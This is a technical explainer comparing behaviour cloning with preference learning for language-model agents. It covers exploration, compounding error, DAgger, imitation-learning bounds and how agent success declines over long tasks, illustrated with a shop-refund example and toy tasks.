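# Cloning expert trajectories or learning from preferences: exploration and error in language-model agents

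## What do cloning and preference learning each ask of an agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that calls a tool or chooses an action, reads the result, and acts again. Developers often train such an agent by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on records of an expert, either a person or a stronger model, completing tasks. This method is called behaviour cloning in older robotics research because the agent learns to copy the expert. Preference learning instead uses pairs of better and worse behaviour on the same task, and training shifts the agent towards the better one. The main argument for using it on agents is that an agent that only copies never finds out how its environment works.

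### A refund request

Take an agent that answers customers for an online shop. A customer asks for a refund on their last order. The agent can look up the order, read the refund policy, ask the customer a question, or issue a refund. A competent clerk might do this:

1. Look up the order. It contains a water bottle and a desk lamp, both delivered nine days ago.
2. Read the policy. The shop refunds items within 30 days of delivery, once the customer has confirmed which item.
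3. Ask which item the customer means. It is the lamp.
4. Refund the lamp.

The set-up is a cut-down version of the retail tasks that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark.

The agent's environment is everything that responds to it, here the shop's tools and the customer. The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including what the database holds, what the customer wants, and what has happened so far. The agent never sees the full state. After each action, it receives an observation, such as the contents of the order or the customer's reply. In τ-bench, the same tool call on the same database always gives the same result, but a second language model plays the customer and may word its answers differently on every run.

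A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with the instruction, actions and observations in order. It is also called a rollout if the agent produced it by acting in the environment. The horizon is the number of decisions, which is four for the clerk above. As Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, the agent partly sets its own horizon because finishing is one of the available actions. For example, an agent that skips the policy step finishes in three decisions.

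The final reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the whole attempt. τ-bench gives 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything required, and 0 otherwise. This check is fast and objective, but an agent that guessed "lamp" and issued the refund without asking would also score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score does not guarantee that the agent followed the policy.

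### What cloning trains

The agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the set of probabilities that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each possible next action, given the history so far. Let $u$ be the instruction, $a_j$ the $j$-th action and $o_j$ the observation that follows it. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write a trajectory of $n$ actions as $e = (u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{n-1}, a_n)$ and its probability as

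$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1}).$$

This formula gives only the agent's share of the probability. The probability of the whole exchange also depends on how likely the environment is to return each observation. The formula leaves those factors out because they do not contain $\theta$, so training cannot change them.

If the agent takes the clerk's action with probability 0.9 at each of the four steps, it reproduces the clerk's exact trajectory with probability $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Some of the other trajectories would work just as well, such as one that reads the policy before looking up the order.

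Cloning raises the probability of expert trajectories. In practice the developer joins the instruction, actions and observations into one long string of tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A} \log \pi_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k}),$$

where $A$ is the set of positions that belong to the expert's actions and $t_{<k}$ is everything before position $k$. Many agents write out some reasoning before each action, and Song and colleagues count that text as part of the action.

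The observations are in $t_{<k}$ but not in $A$. When the model learns to produce "refund the lamp", the customer's answer is in its context, and it needs that answer to choose the lamp over the bottle, but it isn't trained to predict the answer. Observations are usually left out of the loss because the environment writes them, so a deployed agent never has to. *WebDancer* (2025), which trains agents to research questions on the web, adds that masking them keeps external feedback from interfering with learning. Practice varies more for the reasoning text. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) applies the likelihood loss only where the model commits to a decision, for example in a tool call, and uses a penalty to keep the reasoning close to the original model's.

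Masking bears on the complaint about cloning because observations show what an action did, and the standard loss doesn't directly train the model to predict them. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested the alternative on 50,000 recorded sessions at a computer terminal. They trained one copy of a model on the action tokens alone and another on the observations as well, which made up about 45% of the data. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the two copies of their 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% and 4.4% of tasks per attempt after SFT. Both copies then went through the same online reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts tasks and learns from its scores. After that, the copy trained on observations as well solved 7.2% of tasks, and the copy trained on actions alone solved 5.6%.

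Results with an 8-billion-parameter model were mixed. The copy with observation training did worse than the action-only copy on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks when it had sixteen tries at each (27.0% against 23.6%). These gaps come to a handful of tasks. Action-only training also left the model worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before any fine-tuning, which may be the more telling result. It suggests that cloning can make an agent lose some of what it already knew about the consequences of its actions.

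### What a preference pair adds

Suppose the shop also has a record of the agent looking up the order and then immediately refunding both items. This record and the clerk's trajectory form a preference pair, meaning two attempts at the same request with one marked better. Both attempts start by looking up the order, but then the clerk reads the policy and the agent issues the refund. A smaller pair could consist of just those two second actions.

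Training on the pair is meant to make the better behaviour more likely relative to the worse one. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures this change against the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model usually saved at the end of SFT.

Cloning makes the hasty refund less likely only because it makes the clerk's action more likely and probabilities have to add up to one. Every other action becomes less likely for the same reason, including harmless ones. A preference pair specifically marks the hasty refund as the action to avoid, but this requires a record of the mistake and a way to identify it as one. Often the final reward is used to identify mistakes, and then the flaw in τ-bench's check matters again, because an attempt that guessed right without asking would count as a success.

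### The claim, and what "explore" means in it

Song and colleagues (2024) write that behaviour cloning "lacks the ability to explore the environment, leading to sub-optimal policies". Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same argument about tool use in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, writing that copying an expert "fails to adequately explore the environment" and can produce suboptimal strategies. Both papers then use DPO. Song and colleagues pair the agent's failed attempts with the expert's successful ones, while Chen and colleagues pair good and bad tool calls from ChatGPT's searches.

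In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a more recent version of the claim without using the word "explore". They say that a cloned agent never observes the results of actions the expert did not take, which limits its ability to recover from errors. This version is easier to assess, because "explore" has at least three meanings in this literature and how well the claim holds up depends on which one is meant.

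#### Trying varied actions while collecting training data

The oldest meaning of exploration comes from reinforcement learning. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a language model explores during this training mainly through random sampling. Developers can increase the randomness by raising the sampling temperature or adding a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. Song and colleagues seem to use this meaning, since their table of training methods classifies as exploratory those in which the agent gathers its own rollouts.

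In this sense the claim is true by definition, because a cloned agent does not act during training. The only open question is how much this hurts its performance. But that does not by itself make preference learning the remedy. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the agent's own successful rollouts, also passes in Song and colleagues' table, and it uses no preference pairs. Chen and colleagues' method does use preference pairs, but ChatGPT does all the searching, so the model they train tries nothing itself before the preference training.

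#### Gathering information during a task

Exploring here means finding things out on the job before committing to a final action, which is how *Learning to Explore* (2026) uses the word. The agent explores when it looks up the order, reads the policy or asks about the item. Cloning has no inherent problem with this. If the expert asks before refunding, the copy learns to do the same. Problems arise when the copy needs to find out something the expert already knew, or when the shop's tools have changed since the expert's demonstrations.

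Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measure this ability separately from success. They put an agent in an environment with no task and up to 100 steps to look around. Beforehand they draw up a list of $M$ things that a competent explorer should find, such as reachable rooms and usable objects. The score is the fraction found,

$$\text{ECC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \text{ found}],$$

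where $c_i$ is the $i$-th item and ECC stands for exploration checkpoint coverage. Agents that had learned by reinforcement learning on task rewards did not reliably explore well. Many stopped early or kept going back to the same few places. That is awkward for anyone who wants to pin poor information-gathering on cloning in particular, since these agents had done plenty of acting for themselves.

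#### Keeping a varied set of actions likely

The last meaning concerns how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible actions. One policy might put 99% on a single next action, while another spreads it over five sensible ones. Researchers measure the spread by entropy, which is higher when the probability is more even, or by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that the standard SFT loss pushes probability towards the one recorded answer, leaving fewer alternatives for later reinforcement learning to try. This version of the claim needs to be tested by experiment.

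Reinforcement learning, like cloning, may also narrow the range of an agent's attempts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found that reinforcement learning in unfamiliar environments made pass@k fall markedly even as the success rate on single attempts rose slightly. More varied attempts are not always better, however. For customer service, Yao and colleagues propose pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. A shop needs its refunds handled correctly every time, so one success in eight tries is not enough.

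Varied actions are neither necessary nor sufficient for gathering information. A policy that always looks up the order, reads the policy and asks can gather information very well, while one that refunds items at random can learn nothing. In practice, poor information gathering and low variety often occur together. *Align While Search* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for objects in a series of households, with a new layout and hiding place each time. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct, so the agent was largely repeating one search routine in every house. The repetition persisted after the model was fine-tuned on expert trajectories, which is evidence that cloning does not cure it, but not that cloning causes it.

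### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the experiments use a small set of test environments.

- *WebShop* (2022) is a mock shopping site with over 1.1 million real products, where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a description.
- *ScienceWorld* (2022) is a text simulation with 30 kinds of task from elementary-school science, such as boiling water.
- *ALFWorld* (2020) sets household chores in text, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere, and scores only success or failure.
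- ToolBench, from *ToolLLM* (2023), asks the agent to answer requests by calling some of more than 16,000 real web services.
- *StableToolBench* (2024) replaces those live services, which can change or go offline, with stored and simulated responses.
- τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each with a simulated customer, a database and a written policy.
- τ²-bench, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), adds telephone support, where the customer has tools too and the agent must talk them through steps like turning off airplane mode.
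- The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), checks whether a model writes correct function calls, and has since grown to cover tasks with several steps.

Most of the tasks are short. In Song and colleagues' data, the expert averages 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld. Scores on the τ-bench family need to be reported with a date, because the current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, corrected wrong answers and ambiguities in the older retail, airline and telecom tasks.

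## Why can small imitation errors ruin a long task?

Expert trajectories cover only the situations the expert encountered. A cloned agent that makes a mistake may reach a situation they don't cover, where it is more likely to make further mistakes, a problem called compounding error. In the classic analysis, the damage can at worst grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. More recent theory shows that cloning can avoid much of this growth, and sometimes all of it, under assumptions that language-model agents only partly meet.

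### Trained on the expert's states, tested in its own

In the refund example, the clerk always confirms the item before refunding it. Suppose the clone refunds both items straight away, and the customer writes back that they wanted to keep the water bottle. A good clerk would apologise and find out whether the shop can reverse the refund. But the clerk in the training records never made this mistake, so no record shows how to repair it. The SFT loss was computed only on histories the expert produced, so a low loss is weak evidence about what the model will do after making the mistake.

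This problem is known as distribution mismatch. The training data come from states the expert visits, whereas the deployed agent's states depend on its own earlier actions. Most supervised learning has no such feedback; for example, an image classifier that mislabels one photo does not change which photo comes next.

More expert data may not help, because more examples of success still don't show how to recover from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human's laps. The controller kept falling off the track, and extra laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and rarely showed how to get back from the edge. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles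 from some distance away. The controller trained to imitate it often got stuck against an obstacle, since it had no example of getting free.

Language-model agents have an extra difficulty because they read their whole history. If an agent looks up the wrong order, it can then look up the right one, and the shop's database is unharmed. But the wrong lookup stays in the context, so the history will never again exactly match one of the expert's. Whether that matters depends on how the model reacts to a history with a mistake in it.

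Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less affected by these errors, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the effect.

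The experiment supports the idea that mistakes lead to more mistakes. It doesn't show that cloning agent trajectories causes the effect, because it tested general-purpose models. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training itself is the cause, because it rewards a model for continuing in the manner of the text so far.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage that imitation errors can cause. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps, with at most one point per step. Let $\pi^*$ be an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, and let $\hat\pi$ be its clone. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at step $t$ in the states that the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps.

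The clone loses nothing while it matches the expert. The probability that it has departed from the expert's path by step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_1 + \cdots + \epsilon_t$, which cannot exceed $H\epsilon$. Once it has departed, it may lose the full point at every step. Adding this up over all the steps gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \epsilon_s \le H^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake can spoil.

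Consider a task of 50 steps in which the clone has a 1% chance of error at each step and earns one point per correct step. The probability of a faultless run is $0.99^{50}$, or 0.605. If the clone never recovers, a first error at step $t$ costs that step and all later ones, which makes $H - t + 1$ points. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50} (50 - t + 1)\,(0.01)\,(0.99)^{t-1} \approx 10.9.$$

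If each error affects only its own step, the expected loss is $50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$ points. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the twentyfold difference comes from whether the agent can recover. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, including five and fourteen steps, which are close to the average lengths of the expert's trajectories in WebShop and ScienceWorld, respectively.

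| Steps | Chance of a faultless run | Expected loss with no recovery | Expected loss if an error costs one step | Bound $H^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.869 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 37.2 | 1.0 | 100 |

Compounding errors have little effect on the short benchmarks unless the error rate is well above 1% per step. At 5%, the chance of completing 14 steps without an error drops to 0.49.

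The expected loss also depends on the scoring rule. Most agent benchmarks give a single point for completing the task, so a ruined run loses one point however early it went wrong. Under that rule, the expected loss in the 50-step example without recovery is $1 - 0.605 = 0.395$, and the general bound becomes $H\epsilon$, which is linear in the horizon. A long task can still become nearly impossible, but the famous bound is quadratic in the horizon because it counts every spoiled step separately.

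*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, a clone's error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that committing to short blocks of actions, or adding noise while the expert demonstrates, can prevent this. Tool calls are discrete choices, for which error grows at most polynomially.

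### Asking the expert about the clone's mistakes

If the trouble is that the data lack the clone's own states, an obvious fix is to collect them. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record expert trajectories and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
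4. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation.

In the shop, the clerk would read a conversation in which the agent had already refunded both items, and write the next message. This gives the agent examples of how to repair its own mistakes. Developers can also let the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds, because a poor first policy may reach states that a better one never would.

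How much this helps depends on $u$, the most extra loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Looking up the wrong order has a small $u$, since the clerk can then look up the right one. Refunding the bottle may have a large $u$ if the shop can't reverse the refund. A task is recoverable when $u$ stays small as the horizon grows.

Ross and colleagues prove their bound by imagining a series of hybrid policies. In the $t$-th hybrid, the clone takes the first $t$ actions and the expert takes the rest. The hybrid with $t = 0$ is the expert, and the one with $t = H$ is the clone. Moving from one hybrid to the next hands over a single decision. That matters only if the clone disagrees with the expert at that step, and then it costs at most $u$. Adding up the $H$ handovers gives

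$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le u H \epsilon',$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the average probability of disagreement in the states that the clone itself reaches. With $u = 1$ and $\epsilon' = 0.01$, the 50-step task loses 0.5 points at most, as in the example where each error costs one step. If $u$ grows in proportion to $H$, the square comes back.

The formula applies to any policy. Unlike plain cloning, DAgger is designed to make $\epsilon'$ small. It needs a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uH$, and some policy the model can represent must imitate the expert well across all the states collected. In the kart game, the controller no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. Expert corrections of this kind have since been applied to language-model agents, but they count as an improvement to supervised training.

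DAgger cannot help in every environment. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies environments with a finite set of states $S$ and no structure for generalising from one state to another. With $N$ expert trajectories, cloning a deterministic expert loses at most on the order of $|S|H^2/N$ points. The paper then constructs environments in which every learner loses about that much, even one that can query the expert during $N$ runs of its own. The learner has no data on what the expert would do, or where each action leads, in states it never visited, and these environments are built so that a wrong action there loses points for the rest of the task.

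Rajaraman and colleagues also found that cloning needs only one expert trajectory to perfectly solve the example that Ross and Bagnell had used to show that quadratic loss can happen. The example assumes a policy that makes errors at rate $\epsilon$ and works out the consequences. It doesn't address whether training on the available data would ever produce such a policy, a question that later work took up.

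### When cloning does not compound

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra argued that cloning had a worse reputation than it deserved. They fixed the number of expert trajectories, rather than the error rate per step, and asked how much a clone trained on those trajectories would lose. They assumed that training minimises the log loss (the SFT loss defined earlier) and that the expert's policy is realisable, meaning that some setting of the model's weights would represent it exactly.

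Suppose the expert is deterministic. Let $p$ be the probability that the clone departs from the expert at any point during the task, and let $R$ be the largest possible total reward. A run with no departure goes just as it would have for the expert, so the clone's expected reward is at most $Rp$ below the expert's. The log loss of a trajectory is the sum of the log losses on its actions, so it measures how likely the clone is to reproduce the entire trajectory. Minimising it therefore controls $p$ directly.

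Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the bound that makes this precise. For a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that the model could learn, $n$ expert trajectories and a small failure probability $\delta$, it implies that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le Rp \le \frac{2R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

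The horizon $H$ does not appear explicitly on the right-hand side of the bound. If the agent earns one point per step, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound on the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If it earns a single point for completing the task, $R$ is 1 and the bound is the same for a task of 10 steps as for one of 1,000.

This does not contradict the quadratic bound. A longer expert trajectory contains more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the horizon grows. If errors are evenly spread, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 60.5% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. It needs a 0.5% error rate to have the same chance over 100 steps, and twice as many examples per trajectory may well lower the rate that far.

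That only works if the same parameters make the decisions at every step. An agent with a separate policy for each step would learn step 90 only from examples of step 90. Then $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $H$, and the quadratic loss would return when rewards are dense. Rajaraman and colleagues' result fits this pattern, because in their worst case the expert can choose separately for each state at each step.

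Experts that act with some randomness are harder to clone. The clone has to match a set of probabilities, and a single trajectory reveals little about them. The general guarantee that Rohatgi and colleagues give, for a reward between 0 and 1, is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

When the expert's choices are partly random, the bound on the loss still doesn't depend on the length of the task, but halving it takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues refine this bound with a term for how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. Variation that doesn't change the outcome, such as two polite ways of asking which item the customer means, therefore requires far fewer extra trajectories.

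They checked the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. For each, they trained clones on different numbers of expert trajectories and varied the horizon. The gap between clone and expert did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly with longer horizons in BeamRider. These are good tests of the mathematics, but both tasks repeat similar situations many times, so a longer run provides a lot of relevant practice. A 50-step customer-service task may contain decisions that come up only once.

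Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policy class, letting the learner question the expert does not improve on cloning in the worst case. They allow that interaction may still help if it lets a simpler policy succeed, if the expert can report how much each action hurts performance, or if the learner reaches states that reveal more about the expert than ordinary demonstrations do.

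### How well do language-model agents fit the theory?

Several of the assumptions fit language-model agents: SFT minimises log loss, one network makes all the decisions, and most benchmarks give one point for success. These conditions favour cloning more than the quadratic bound suggests, and papers that cite the bound as if it described SFT on success-or-failure tasks overstate their case.

The bound cannot, however, usefully predict how well a given agent will do. Counting every possible setting of 8 billion weights at 16 bits each gives a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 89 billion, so the bound provides no guarantee until the developer has more than 177 billion trajectories. Fine-tuning starts from a capable model and surely needs far fewer, but the formula doesn't give that number. It does explain how the loss scales with the horizon, provided that the expert is realisable.

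Realisability, the assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy, is the most doubtful assumption. Developers often train a much smaller model to imitate a large one, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that the smaller model may be unable to represent the larger one's policy. The assumption also fails when the expert acted on information the agent lacks, because no policy based on the agent's history can then reproduce the expert's choices.

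A small example shows how log loss can go wrong here. Suppose the model can learn only two policies, neither of which matches the expert:

- Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 99% of tasks. On the other 1%, it gives the expert's action a probability of only one half at every step.
- Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.995 at every step of every task.

Over 50 steps, A has an average log loss of about 0.35 and B about 0.25, so SFT selects B. But A completes at least 99% of tasks without a fault, and B only 78%. At 200 steps, B falls to 37% while A stays at 99%, and SFT still selects B. Log loss penalizes A heavily for being very wrong on a few tasks, while B's small errors accumulate over a long task.

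Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this kind of amplification is general. They measure how far the learned policy's distribution over trajectories is from the expert's, using squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. Up to a statistical error that vanishes with more data, they ask for the smallest factor $C$ such that

$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*).$$

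If $C$ is a constant, the learned policy is nearly as good as the best one available, whatever the horizon $H$. For log loss, $C$ grows at least in proportion to $H$, even when no policy in the class gives extremely low probabilities to anything. Without that condition, $C$ can be infinite.

The data contain enough information to do better. A statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator achieves a constant $C$, but it requires optimisation that is impractical for large models. Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used in online imitation methods, has a $C$ of at least order $H$. Collecting states from the clone's own runs, as DAgger does, therefore isn't enough by itself to bring $C$ below order $H$.

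*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues instead that a learner that is bound to make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt performance. In the example above, running both policies and counting completed tasks would show that A is better. This is a good argument for letting an agent act and scoring the results. But it applies equally to preference learning, rejection sampling and online reinforcement learning, so it is not a reason to choose preference pairs in particular.

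#### Better imitation without better results

Success does not always rise as an agent gets better at predicting the expert. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate successful trajectories from two much larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large-2. They used 32,000 training episodes for WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser. They tried several learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, and tracked task success and the likelihood the model assigned to expert trajectories.

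The loss was a poor guide to which cloned model would succeed. On new configurations of tasks from the training set, the learning rate that produced the worst predictions of the expert produced the most successful agent. On entirely new tasks, models trained at different learning rates ended with similar likelihoods, but one had almost completely lost its ability to do the tasks. Cloning could still help, and training only on trajectories with written reasoning raised success by nearly 15% over the original model.

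Caccia and colleagues blame both training on states that the expert chose and a loss of the reasoning ability that the model had before. Their error analysis supports the second explanation better. In one training run that they examined closely, the agent did best after 5,120 samples and deteriorated sharply after that. When asked to switch to another user, later versions of the agent always began by clicking the same button, the one used as an example in the prompt. They had also mostly stopped writing out any reasoning. An agent that gets its first action wrong has not yet left the expert's states, so compounding errors cannot have caused that mistake.

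The study averaged only two training runs per setting, so the ranking of learning rates may be partly noise. Still, the mismatch between loss and success makes sense, because most tokens in a trajectory are wording that could vary without affecting the outcome, and only a few decide it. A model can lower its average loss by predicting the wording better while getting worse at those few tokens.

### What happens to success as tasks get longer

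If an agent had the same accuracy $a$ at every step and any error were fatal, it would complete a task of $H$ steps with probability $a^H$, which declines geometrically as $H$ grows. From this, Sinha and colleagues derive the task length at which success falls to one half, $\ln 0.5 / \ln a$, or 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Small improvements in per-step accuracy therefore greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete, whatever the training method.

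Recent measurements roughly follow this pattern. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyzed 10,664 trajectories from several models and kinds of task. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve best fit the decline in success as tasks got longer. In the other eight, success dropped once tasks passed a threshold length, and strong models were nearly perfect up to that point. The kind of task affected how fast success declined almost as much as the choice of model did.

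*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a steeper drop at first. Across ten models and 23,392 episodes, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. Long tasks were roughly four times the length, so geometric decline would have given it about 33% on them, but it solved only 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist in their mistakes. Persistence can't fully explain the shortfall, because the geometric curve already treats every error as fatal. Longer tasks could also have harder steps, and the levelling off at the longest durations suggests that the groups of tasks differ in more than length.

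*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant over the length of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Under this model, an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50%. Ord now thinks the risk declines as a task goes on, which would be the opposite of compounding.

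Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind cannot establish whether risk changes within a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half a 5% risk, average success is 51% at 50 steps and 46% at 100. The agent seems to fail much less often in the second half of a long task because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, even though the risk per step within each task stays constant. The same mixing can flatten the curve even when the risk within each task is rising.

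Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Many tasks therefore seem to be either within an agent's reach or beyond it, and chance errors along the way matter less than the simple model assumes.

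To test the effect of length, Zhao had two open reasoning models carry out the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the shared steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the shared first steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, but the result gives another reason why agents fail on long tasks. A longer task can make even the first steps harder, before the agent has made any mistake that could compound.

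## Why may a cloned agent fail to explore?

A cloned agent may explore too little for three separate reasons. First, the expert may have known something that the agent needs to find out, so the agent can fail even when it copies the expert as well as possible. This differs from compounding error, which starts when the agent departs from the expert. Second, successful demonstrations don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Third, fine-tuning may concentrate probability on a few actions, which leaves later training with little variety to learn from.

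A toy task helps distinguish these. A key is in one of four drawers, picked at random for each attempt, and the correct drawer is written on a note on the desk. Opening any drawer ends the attempt, which succeeds only if the key is inside. The expert already knows where the key is, so every demonstration is a single action, opening the right drawer.

### What successful demonstrations leave out

Suppose the rules change so that opening a wrong drawer carries no penalty and the agent may try again. The demonstrations stay the same, because the expert never opens a wrong drawer. But an agent could now ignore the note and open the drawers one after another, which would have been reckless under the old rules. A method that learns only from the demonstrations must produce the same agent under both sets of rules, so it can't learn whether trial and error is safe.

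The online shop has the same problem if its clerk always refunds the original card. The records then contain no evidence about whether offering store credit would be harmless, useful when a card has expired, or impossible to undo.

A language model can often guess what an untried action would do, such as opening a drawer or issuing a refund, because its training text describes many similar actions. Its guesses are least reliable about details specific to one environment, such as how a particular shop's refund tool handles an order with two items.

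Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, isolated the effect of leaving the consequences of bad moves out of the training data. They trained transformer models to write out routes across a 20-by-20 grid in which some cells carried a heavy penalty. One set of models was trained only on expert routes, which avoided those cells. Another set was trained on routes in which a novice ignored the penalties and an expert took over once the novice had spent two moves in a row in penalty cells.

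The researchers then started the models inside a penalty cell, where no expert route went. The models trained only on expert routes failed to produce valid routes to the goal. The models whose training included corrected mistakes often reached it, sometimes by the best route. But they had also picked up the novice's bad habit of tending to walk through penalty cells when the direct route crossed them, while the expert-only models generally went around.

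Yu and colleagues fixed much of this by labeling each stretch of a route as the work of a novice or an expert, then asking for an expert route at test time. With only 500 pure expert routes in the data (0.5%), models trained with labels reproduced the expert's exact route about 30% of the time on these harder trials, while models trained without labels almost never did. Records of bad actions are therefore useful when something in the data marks them as bad. Preference pairs are one way to mark them, but here ordinary next-token prediction with labels was enough.

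### An expert who already knows the answer

Under the original rules of the drawer task, the best possible clone can only guess. Let $q_i$ be the probability that it gives to opening drawer $i$. The key is in each drawer a quarter of the time, so the average SFT loss is

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log q_i,$$

which is smallest when every $q_i$ is 1/4. The loss is then $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and the clone succeeds on 25% of its attempts. A million more demonstrations would change neither number. An agent that reads the note first succeeds every time. But the expert never read it, so giving any probability to reading it would only raise the clone's loss.

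Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between such an expert and its clone the imitation gap. Let $s$ be the full state, which the expert sees, and $o$ the part of it that the clone sees. They prove that the ideal clone's policy is

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) \mid o\right],$$

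the average of what the expert does in all the states that look the same to the clone. The proof allows the clone any policy that depends on $o$ alone, so a larger model would not close the gap.

A clone that lacks the expert's knowledge learns an average of the expert's actions, which can be a very bad policy. In one experimental task, an agent faces several doors. The first is worth 1 point and opens with a code that the agent has to discover by trial and error. One of the others is worth 2 points, and the rest lose 2 points each. The expert knows which door is worth 2 points and always opens it, so it never demonstrates how to search for the code. With four doors, a perfect clone picks at random among the last three and scores $(2 - 2 - 2)/3$, or about −0.67 on average, although it could have earned 1 point by working out the code.

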